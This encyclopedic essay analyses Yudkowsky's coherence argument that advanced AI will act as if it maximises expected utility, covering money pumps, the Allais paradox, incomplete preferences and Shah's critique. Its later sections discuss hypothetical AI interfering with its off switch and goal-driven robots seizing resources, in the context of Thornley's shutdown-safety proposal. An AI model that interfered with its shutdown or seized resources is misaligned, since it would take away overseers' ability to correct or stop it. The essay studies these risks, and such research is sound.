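# Yudkowsky's coherence argument that advanced agents act as if they have utility functions

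## The argument in the 2016 talk and its three examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 5 May 2016 he gave a talk at Stanford University on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people want. He opened with an argument from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The argument is that an agent behaves as if it had a utility function if it avoids certain self-defeating choices, and that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid them. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about both claims since.

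### The terms

An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. It prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. Often an agent cannot pick an outcome directly and has to pick a lottery, an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the expected utility

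EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a walker gives utility 10 to a dry walk, 4 to an afternoon indoors and 0 to a soaking. If the chance of rain is 50%, the walk has an expected utility of 5, so a walker who maximises expected utility goes out. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers or adding 100 to each would not change the walker's choices.

A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. An agent is coherent if its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

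### The premises

Yudkowsky presented the argument through examples and did not number its steps. The philosopher Adam Bales later numbered them in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which reconstructs the argument from the writings of Yudkowsky and a predecessor, Steve Omohundro. In the terms above, the argument is as follows.

1. An agent that is not coherent will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
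2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore a sufficiently advanced agent will be coherent: it will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

"As if" here means that an observer who assumed the machine stores a table of utilities and computes averages would predict its behaviour correctly. The claim doesn't require the machine to actually do this.

Yudkowsky used the conclusion to justify discussing future AI in terms of its utility function rather than a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. According to the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he held that there are many ways to look at agents, but that advanced ones will behave as if they have consistent utility functions once "we have pumped most of the qualitatively bad behavior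 out of them". The rest of the talk reasons from utility functions. In its best-known example, a robot has utility 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it keeps pouring because another bucket always makes a full cauldron slightly more probable. This kind of reasoning requires the conclusion to be informative as well as true, so Bales adds a premise that knowing it helps people predict what the system will do.

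In his notes to the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky calls the arguments standard and refers readers to a textbook. Omohundro had already applied such arguments to AI in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he argued that self-improvement drives AI systems towards the rational agent of economic theory. Earlier theorists had started from axioms of rational choice. In a lecture the same year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it was hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey any particular axioms, and that it was much stronger to show that the machine loses something by violating them. He used the term "vulnerabilities" for these weak points, where an agent uses up resources with no benefit by its own standards.

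Omohundro also gave a reason for premise 2. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had never removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors had never seen a shiny bumper. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for such flaws in advance, including how it might fail in situations it had never been in, and would have an incentive to repair them.

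In a fuller treatment, the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that people will be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much cleverer than they are, so it will look coherent to them. He says in a footnote that his demonstrations are not theorems, only intuitive grounds for thinking that a theorem ought to exist. The same is true of the three examples in the talk, all of which support premise 1.

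### Three cities and a taxi

Yudkowsky's first agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If it starts in Berkeley, it pays for a ride to San Francisco, then one to San Jose, then one back to Berkeley. It has paid three fares to end up where it started, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trip again. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, so Berkeley's number would have to be higher than itself.

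The example doesn't determine which city the agent should like best. In the essay, which uses pizza toppings instead of cities, Yudkowsky points out that there are six ways to rank three things without ties, and any of them stops the spending. The example assumes only that each preference is strong enough for the agent to pay a fare to satisfy it, and that the agent has some other use for the money or the time.

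The example assumes an agent that doesn't plan ahead, though. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works through a case of this form by reasoning backwards from the last trade, which the agent can do if it knows in advance that exactly three rides are on offer. Once in San Jose, the agent would take the ride to Berkeley. Leaving San Francisco therefore means ending up in Berkeley with less money, and the agent prefers staying in San Francisco to that. So it takes only the first ride, to San Francisco, and the pump fails because the agent has paid one fare for a city it prefers to the one it left.

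Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the money first. Applied to the cities, with free rides, his improved pump has three offers. The agent starts in Berkeley and can pay a small fee to settle there for good. If it declines, it can settle in San Jose. If it declines that too, it can choose between San Francisco and staying in Berkeley. At the last step it would choose San Francisco. Knowing this, it would take San Jose at the second step, because it prefers San Jose to San Francisco. It therefore pays the fee at the first step, because it prefers Berkeley minus a small fee to San Jose. It could have stayed in Berkeley for free by turning everything down, so the foresight that defeats the naive pump does not protect an agent with circular preferences from this one.

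### The hospital budget

The second example is a hospital administrator with $1.2 million to spend. Yudkowsky's slides, *AI Alignment* (2016), list four options, which are $1 million for a sick child's liver transplant, $500,000 to maintain an MRI machine, $400,000 for an anaesthetic monitor and $200,000 for surgical tools. The administrator cannot afford them all. Suppose the administrator cares only about how many lives the money saves. Yudkowsky claims that if no reallocation would save more lives, there must be some figure X such that the administrator funds everything costing less than $X per life and nothing costing more.

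The reasoning is an exchange argument. Suppose the administrator funds a programme that saves one life for every $800,000 and rejects another that would save one for every $200,000. Moving $800,000 from the first to the second would lose one life and save four without changing total spending, so the original plan was not the best. In a plan that no such swap can improve, nothing funded costs more per life than anything rejected, and any X between the two groups' costs describes the administrator's choices. The administrator need not have a figure in mind. If everything funded costs less than $500,000 per life and everything rejected costs more than $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe the behaviour equally well.

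But the swap works only if money can move in small amounts, and some purchases, such as a hospital scanner, are all-or-nothing. Suppose the administrator has a budget of $10 million and three projects that must be funded in full or not at all. One costs $6 million and saves 7 lives, at about $857,000 a life. The other two cost $5 million each and save 5 lives each, at $1 million a life. The administrator can fund the first project and save 7 people, leaving $4 million unspent, or fund the other two and save 10. The best plan therefore skips the project that is cheapest per life. No value of X produces this plan, because any threshold high enough to admit the two $5 million projects also admits the $6 million one.

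Yudkowsky saw part of the difficulty. In the essay he restricts the rule to options that are "small enough or granular enough", and considers an administrator whose last $4 million is not enough to fund a good $5 million project. He maintains that this administrator would still buy all the best options they could afford. That is not true in general, because an administrator with a $10 million budget can afford the $6 million project and is still right not to fund it.

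This matters less than it might seem. Someone who picks the ten-life plan is still maximising a utility function, the number of lives saved. The claim that there is a single price per life fails, but premise 1 doesn't require a claim that strong.

Not everyone counts all lives equally, and the essay also has an example for people who value several things at once. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her, she would have been better off not trading, as long as she likes apples. She gave four apples for each orange she got, but accepted only two or three apples for each orange she gave up.

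In the talk, Yudkowsky mentions an experiment whose subjects grew very angry at an administrator for even thinking about such a choice. The essay identifies it as Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In the experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In half the versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on other hospital needs. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert turned Johnny down and 2.45 when he saved him. Outrage was also higher when Robert deliberated for a long time (4.48) than when he decided quickly (3.23), so Yudkowsky is right that people resent the weighing itself, but their anger depended mostly on what Robert decided. Their desire to punish him was modest, at 3.01 out of 7.

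The experiment also doesn't fully support the use Yudkowsky makes of it. In the story, the money could instead have gone to better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors, but nobody told the subjects that these would save lives. A person can object to trading a child's life for salaries and still want a fixed budget to save as many people as possible, so the subjects' anger doesn't show that they would waste lives.

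### The Allais paradox

The third example is the only one that involves chance and the only one that bears on *expected* utility. It adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Game 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

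Most people choose A in game 1 and B in game 2. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The choice in game 1 requires

u(1) > 0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0)

and the choice in game 2 requires

0.45 u(5) + 0.55 u(0) > 0.5 u(1) + 0.5 u(0)

Subtract 0.5 u(0) from both sides of the second line and divide by 0.5. The result is 0.9 u(5) + 0.1 u(0) > u(1), which flatly contradicts the first line. The derivation assumes nothing about how fast utility rises with money, so it is no use replying that the fifth million matters less than the first. An agent with a utility function has one question to settle, which is whether the extra $4 million would improve its life by at least a ninth as much as the first million did. If so, it should take B in both games, and if not, A in both. (The usual answers violate Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory.)

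Yudkowsky turns the inconsistency into a loss by using the fact that game 2 is game 1 preceded by a coin toss. The agent plays game 1 if the coin lands heads and gets nothing if it lands tails. A switch, which starts at A, determines which option the agent will play. Before the toss, the agent faces game 2, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, the agent then faces game 1, prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

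Yudkowsky leaves out what happens when the coin lands tails, where the agent gets nothing and has already spent the first penny. The claim that the agent's choices are dominated depends on this case.

| Coin | Agent that leaves the switch alone | Agent that pays at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1 million | $1 million less two cents |
| Tails | nothing | a loss of one cent |

Paying is worse either way, so it is a dominated strategy.

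As with the taxi, an agent that looks ahead avoids this loss. It foresees that it would move the switch back on heads, which would waste the first penny, so it doesn't pay. But it then misses a lottery it prefers, since before the toss it would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. It could get the better lottery by moving the switch to B and leaving it there, but it cannot trust itself to leave it.

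A small change to the set-up makes the agent pay a penny again, using the same device as Gustafsson's upfront pump. Suppose the switch starts at B, and before the toss the agent can pay a cent to lock it there. The agent foresees that without the lock it would move the switch to A on heads. It prefers B at this stage, so it pays, although it could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, also by Gustafsson, uses arguments about sequences of choices to conclude that Allais preferences are irrational. An agent that could stick to its plan would avoid both the lock and the loss of pennies, but it would have to act against its own preference once the coin had landed.

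Some philosophers think that the usual answers are reasonable and that we should revise expected utility theory instead. The best-developed proposal is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. For a lottery with two outcomes, the agent starts from the utility of the worse one and adds the possible gain, weighted by r(p) instead of by its probability p, where the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the blog M-Phi, gives the mathematics. Expected utility theory is the special case where r(p) = p.

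With the talk's numbers, r(p) = p/(2 − p) reproduces the usual answers if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 0.85 and 1. In game 1, A is worth 0.85 and B about 0.82. In game 2, A is worth about 0.28 and B about 0.29. Squaring the probabilities is a natural way to express caution, but it does not reproduce these answers. The square of 0.45 is the square of 0.9 times the square of 0.5, so anyone who prefers A in game 1 must still prefer A in game 2.

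An agent like this maximises something other than expected utility, and it would still pay for the lock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of such theories either deny that their agents are vulnerable to arguments of this kind or accept that they are and see no fault in it. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics who had challenged her on the Allais preferences and on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

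Another defence keeps expected utility but changes the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different experience from winning nothing in a game one would probably have lost anyway. If the regretful version has a utility of −1 and the other numbers stay the same, B in game 1 is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, less than the sure million's 0.85, while in game 2, B is still better by 0.45 to 0.425. The derivation above no longer works, because "nothing" now stands for two outcomes. With the coin and the switch, moving to B and staying there would mean turning down a sure million on heads, so that plan is worth only 0.4, against 0.425 for leaving the switch at A. The agent therefore leaves the switch at A, pays no pennies and, by its own standards, gives up nothing.

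In the essay, Yudkowsky considers a similar defence, that a person might value the feeling of certainty. He grants that such feelings may be part of what someone cares about, then asks whether a minute of comfort is worth the chance of another $4 million. Perhaps it isn't, but saying so is advice about what to value, and by his own account of the pizza example, coherence doesn't determine what someone should value.

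Adding regret to the outcomes raises the question of which other differences to include. If any difference in how an agent reached an outcome makes it a new outcome, the taxi passenger can say that Berkeley after a round trip is not the Berkeley it left, and no pattern of choices is self-defeating. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. This preserves the money-pump argument, but it requires a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about. The same difficulty appears in its purest form with utility functions over whole histories.

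## The step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

Premise 1 covers every agent that fails to maximise expected utility, but each of Yudkowsky's examples concerns only one kind of failure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, covers all of them. It shows that an agent's choices between lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, so every failure violates at least one axiom.

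In the table, X ≿ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Both p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
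| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, preserves the preference between them. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the choice. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q, pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |

The taxi example supports Transitivity, or at least the part that forbids cyclic preferences. The Allais example supports Independence, since game 2 gives an equal chance of playing game 1 or getting nothing. The hospital example contains no lotteries, and its administrator can already rank any two budgets by the lives they save, so the example assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Nothing in the talk is relevant to Continuity, which an agent would violate if it refused to accept any risk of death, however small, for a dollar.

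The talk also doesn't support Completeness. None of its examples includes an agent that sometimes has no preference at all. The taxi passenger has a definite preference between every pair of cities, and the Allais gambler has one in both games.

### Preferential gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between X and Y. The agent is indifferent if it likes each option at least as much as the other, and it has a preferential gap if it likes neither option at least as much as the other. So an agent that has to choose between X and Y, and doesn't reliably take one of them, isn't necessarily indifferent. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the distinction challenges the view that completeness is too obvious to need an argument.

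One can test for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But suppose someone cannot say whether they would rather have a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help them decide. No utility function fits this pattern, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more utility than the album.

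An agent's preferences can be orderly even if they have gaps. One way to model such an agent is to give it several utility functions, say one favouring jewels and another favouring mementoes, and let it prefer X to Y only when X does better on at least one of them and worse on none. Philosophers had taken such agents seriously before the dispute about AI. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and they argue for revising decision theory to advise people who have them.

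### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay relies on what he calls coherence theorems for the rigorous argument, and names Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem. Other writers cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage or Dutch books. Thornley went through these results and found no theorem whose conclusion is premise 1.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the four axioms and involves no losses or dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem also starts from axioms, and differs mainly in that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

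Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but the losses come from faulty beliefs. Someone who assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They have then spent $1.20 on tickets that are certain to return only $1. An agent can have flawless probabilities and still be unable to choose between an egg and an album. Cox's theorem is also about belief. Under the theorem, degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the structure of probabilities, which has no bearing on what the agent wants.

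Of the theorems listed, only the complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on observations. The small example below uses invented utilities and has no observations.

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 8 | 5 |
| Go without | 0 | 10 |
| Carry a broken umbrella | 0 | 5 |

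The broken umbrella is a dominated choice, since a working one does better in the rain and equally well in the dry. The other two policies are not dominated. Carrying the working umbrella maximises expected utility if the probability of rain is above 5/13, or about 38%, and going without maximises it if the probability is below that. No probability makes the broken umbrella best. In general, according to the theorem, a policy is not dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible situation a probability above zero.

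The proof represents each policy as a point, with its utility in each situation as a coordinate. If the agent can also randomise between policies, the available points form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The points that would dominate a given policy form another convex set. If the policy is undominated, the two sets do not overlap, and a flat surface separates them. The tilt of that surface gives a weight to each situation, and the weights, scaled to add up to one, are the probabilities.

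The theorem derives probabilities from the avoidance of dominated strategies, which is a substantial result, but it requires a number in every cell of the table. It therefore assumes Completeness, an axiom that the talk's examples fail to support. Suppose that in the rain one policy yields the egg and another yields the album. If an agent has a preferential gap between the two, there are no numbers to enter. Thornley wrote in the comments on his post that without Completeness there is no utility function, and therefore no points, surface or probabilities.

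He traces the oversight to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. He thinks Omohundro ignored Completeness and Continuity, and so assumed that any preferences without cycles form a full ranking.

### A money pump for Completeness

Premise 1 could be true even though the theorem is missing. Perhaps agents with gaps in their preferences do lose out, and someone only has to show how. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the obvious money pump in 1997. A is the egg, A− is the egg less a dollar, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.

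1. The agent holds A and can swap it for B.
2. If it swapped, it can now swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may make both. It then has the egg but is a dollar poorer, even though it knew both offers in advance and could have kept the egg without trading.

This agent's preferences allow the losing trades but don't require them, whereas the taxi passenger's preferences drive it round the loop. Thornley therefore gives the agent a rule never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will not take A−, so it either keeps the egg or ends up with the album. The same rule would have protected Alice, the fruit trader in Yudkowsky's essay, from her loss. If she made her swaps because she had no preference between the bundles, the rule forbids only the last swap.

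Following a rule might force an agent to act against its own preferences later on. An agent with Allais preferences that sticks to its plan has this problem once the coin has landed. Thornley proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences does not, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B, which is worse than A. By transitivity, C is worse than A too, so the agent can no longer get anything as good as A. An agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

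The rule depends on the assumption about foresight. An agent that passes up A because it expects something better at the next step, and then finds only two options worse than A, cannot follow the rule. Thornley replies that the problem is then bad information, and that complete preferences would not have helped. Chance causes a similar difficulty. Someone who turns down $50 for a promising lottery ticket, wins nothing and is then offered $49 should obviously take it, but the rule as stated forbids both taking the $49 and ending up with nothing. When a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

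Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences force it to take the loss. The pump relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent has swapped A for the album, it can no longer get A, so taking A− at that point cannot be a mistake. Ending up with A− is still irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson builds his pump on the resulting requirement that a rational agent keep A.

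Thornley's rule breaks the principle because it makes the agent's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. Gustafsson objected in the comments that the agent has no reason at the second step to care about the egg. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself favour the rule, since an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no such reason, but he was asking what advanced AI will do, and for that it is enough that such a system might follow the rule. The coherence argument therefore needs a prediction that advanced agents will ignore the options they gave up, and a principle of rationality doesn't justify that prediction. This seems right, though the fact that a system might follow the rule is also no evidence that it will.

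### Swaps, cycles and definitions

Yudkowsky replied to the post by offering to supply the missing theorem. For Transitivity, he used a loop of penny trades like the taxi rides. For Completeness, he proposed swapping any two incomparable goods in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference between them would not object. He wrote that these arguments, together with the complete class theorem, show that at least one coherence theorem exists.

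But an agent with no preference between two things can refuse to swap them. If it has a rule against taking A− after giving up A, it will refuse the swap that Yudkowsky's argument needs. He assumes that a preferential gap works like indifference, which is the point in dispute. A later comment compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete.

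The loop of penny trades also has a gap, which emerged when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had himself criticised the coherence argument in 2018, tried to show that theorems of the disputed kind exist. Shah imagined an agent that states, for any two worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can lead this agent round a loop in which it pays at every step, and it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, then it will not pay to move from C back to A, because those three moves would form such a loop.

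Thornley accepted this theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, and Transitivity requires more. An agent might prefer San Jose to San Francisco and San Francisco to Berkeley, but have no preference between San Jose and Berkeley. Its preferences contain no cycle, yet they violate Transitivity. If the agent is exactly indifferent between San Jose and Berkeley, it can be money-pumped. It pays a dollar to go from Berkeley to San Francisco and another to go on to San Jose, then accepts one dollar to return to Berkeley, for a net loss of a dollar. If it has a preferential gap between the two cities rather than exact indifference, one dollar may not be enough to make it return, and the pump fails. This argument for Transitivity therefore depends on Completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an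 agent with gaps either.

An agent of this kind can still lose money if it doesn't know what is coming. Given a choice between San Jose and Berkeley, it might pick Berkeley and then pay twice to reach San Jose. An agent that foresaw the fares would start in San Jose. In the same thread, Thornley said he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume such foresight when predicting advanced AI, and that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all, but he did not extend this concession to Completeness.

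Several readers thought Thornley could deny that coherence theorems exist only because of how he defined them. Oliver Habryka compared the post to one announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Shah argued more mildly that any plain English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions, and that this isn't an error unless the missing ones matter to the reader. Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, but that premise 1 still lacks a proof.

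He and Shah eventually agreed that, mathematically, an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. Anyone arguing from this result would have to defend the assumption of complete preferences openly. Habryka found that assumption reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system that violates it. Thornley replied that he was working on one. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that no agent with limited computing power has complete preferences. Habryka agreed, and added that no such agent is perfectly Bayesian either.

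### Whether the gaps would last

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal for switching AI systems off. He wants to build agents with a preferential gap between shutting down and staying on, meaning that they would still prefer neither outcome if one became slightly better. A merely indifferent agent would start to interfere with its off switch as soon as either outcome brought it a small advantage. If advanced agents inevitably complete their preferences, they will lose this gap and the proposal will fail.

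John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences are harmless, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that agents have an incentive to make their preferences complete. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
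| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell let them sign a contract before the offers arrive. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that anchovy stays as likely as before while pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Suppose the chances of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the contract makes them 40%, 30% and 30%. If each man's first, second and third choices have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, John's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and David's from 1.8 to 1.9. If both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

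Here the pair miss a gain but lose no money. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which covers an earlier round of this argument, concedes that talk of money pumps tends to blur the difference between the two. Thornley's rule about options already turned down does not prevent missed gains, so in reply to Wentworth and Lorell he proposed a broader one, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all of the agent's utility functions and better on one. An agent that holds mushroom and expects a chance to trade anchovy for pepperoni therefore takes the anchovy and then the pepperoni, without needing a contract.

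Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, which the agent would accept with probability p, then taking the anchovy now gives it a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with keeping the mushroom, and whichever it picks, it passes up nothing it prefers. Wentworth also noticed that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent is indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and closing them. Thornley conceded this and said he was still looking for a way round it. This is the more serious worry for shutdown, because the agent may close its gaps if doing so loses it nothing.

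The gaps might also close without any decision to close them. An agent that has turned down A for B must from then on act as if it preferred B to A−, a worse version of A, and every further choice adds more such constraints. When readers raised this, Thornley worked out that the process would finish only once the agent had, for every pair of options with a gap between them, turned down something strictly better than one of the pair. That could take a very long time, or never happen. Until then, an observer could detect the gap. For example, an agent that picks A over B, later trades A for B, and then refuses to trade B for A plus a dollar is not indifferent between A and B.

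Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises the idea. Petersen's agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable and avoids any that another of these plans dominated earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences. This result is the strongest evidence against premise 1, since it replaces Thornley's informal argument with a proof.

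Petersen also describes a limit on how far the agent's past can complete its preferences. If no new options appear, its choices between incomparable options stay just as arbitrary. If options appear that the agent had never considered, some gaps in its preferences can close in practice, but not all. If the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare everything within a group and nothing across groups, its choice will always remain arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

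That result requires that if an agent can compare A with B and B with C, it can also compare A with C. The egg and the album don't meet this condition. The owner can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and can probably compare the egg plus a million dollars with the album, but cannot compare the egg with the album. The guarantee therefore covers only options that would remain incomparable however much money was added to one of them, and a designer who wanted to rely on it would have to build an agent with preferences of that kind.

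One commenter doubted that even this would help with shutdown. As the commenter understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start, which may or may not involve someone pressing the button, and then behaves like an agent with complete preferences that wants that plan to succeed. It might then defend the button or press it. Petersen replied that the options an agent would have found acceptable at the outset show where it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. But the theorems only guarantee that the agent avoids losses by its own standards, and it can meet those standards while interfering with its off switch.

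## The step from maximising expected utility to having goals

The talk predicts what advanced agents will do, for instance that the robot with the cauldron will keep pouring. Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that no such prediction follows even if these agents do maximise expected utility, because anything an agent does maximises some utility function.

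Shah used "goal-directed" to mean, roughly, steering towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances. The term has no agreed formal definition. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the preceding post, he counts an agent as goal-directed if it searches for the action that scores best on some measure of goodness. But he admits exceptions, such as an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A".

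### A utility function for any policy

A policy gives the agent's next action after every history, where a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to that point. For any policy at all, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the results over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most anything can earn, so it maximises U. Chance makes no difference, because the policy's next action earns 1 whatever has happened so far.

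Shah's main example is a robot that only twitches. The utility function U assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else, so the robot maximises U perfectly, and nobody can exploit it. But it isn't trying to twitch. A powerful robot that had the goal of twitching as much as possible might seize resources to protect itself, and Shah agreed that it would be a threat. The robot in the example does nothing to prevent a breakdown. If it breaks down, it still maximises some other utility function, one that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at exactly that moment.

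The construction needs a repair if the robot can stop working. Suppose that twitching wears out the motor after three twitches, but that pausing once to oil it would allow a hundred more. Constant twitching then yields a utility of 3 and pausing yields 100, so the robot that always twitches no longer maximises U. We can repair U by having it add nothing after the robot first departs from the policy. A robot that pauses then gets at most 2, for the twitches it made before pausing.

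Shah noted that the construction was not new. Leike, Krueger and colleagues had already given a version with this repair in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In their version, an agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a chosen set. They used it to make a hopeful point, that if the set contains the histories in which an AI does what its user intends, some reward function produces exactly that behaviour. One of the paper's authors pointed out the difference to Shah, who replied that he had assumed a robot that runs for ever, for which either version works.

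A commenter found a utility function for the robot that doesn't refer to its policy. Under this function, each twitch is worth a third as much as one made a step earlier. If a twitch now is worth 1, all later twitches together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch now to secure later ones.

The same reasoning applies to the cauldron example. If a robot pours one bucket and then stops, it maximises a utility function that rewards doing so, and it has no reason to fetch another. The robot in the talk keeps pouring because its utility depends on the cauldron being full. Both robots are coherent, so coherence can't be what makes one of them dangerous.

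Shah makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A utility function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others might wrongly give 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, but that error is harmless. The worry is about utility functions that get some broad human concern wrong, which are a small and special class.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude the strange utility functions either. An agent choosing between ten outcomes faces 45 possible pairs, but if its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes describes them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the theorem shows that if the agent satisfies the four axioms, ten numbers are still enough to describe its preferences, but it doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

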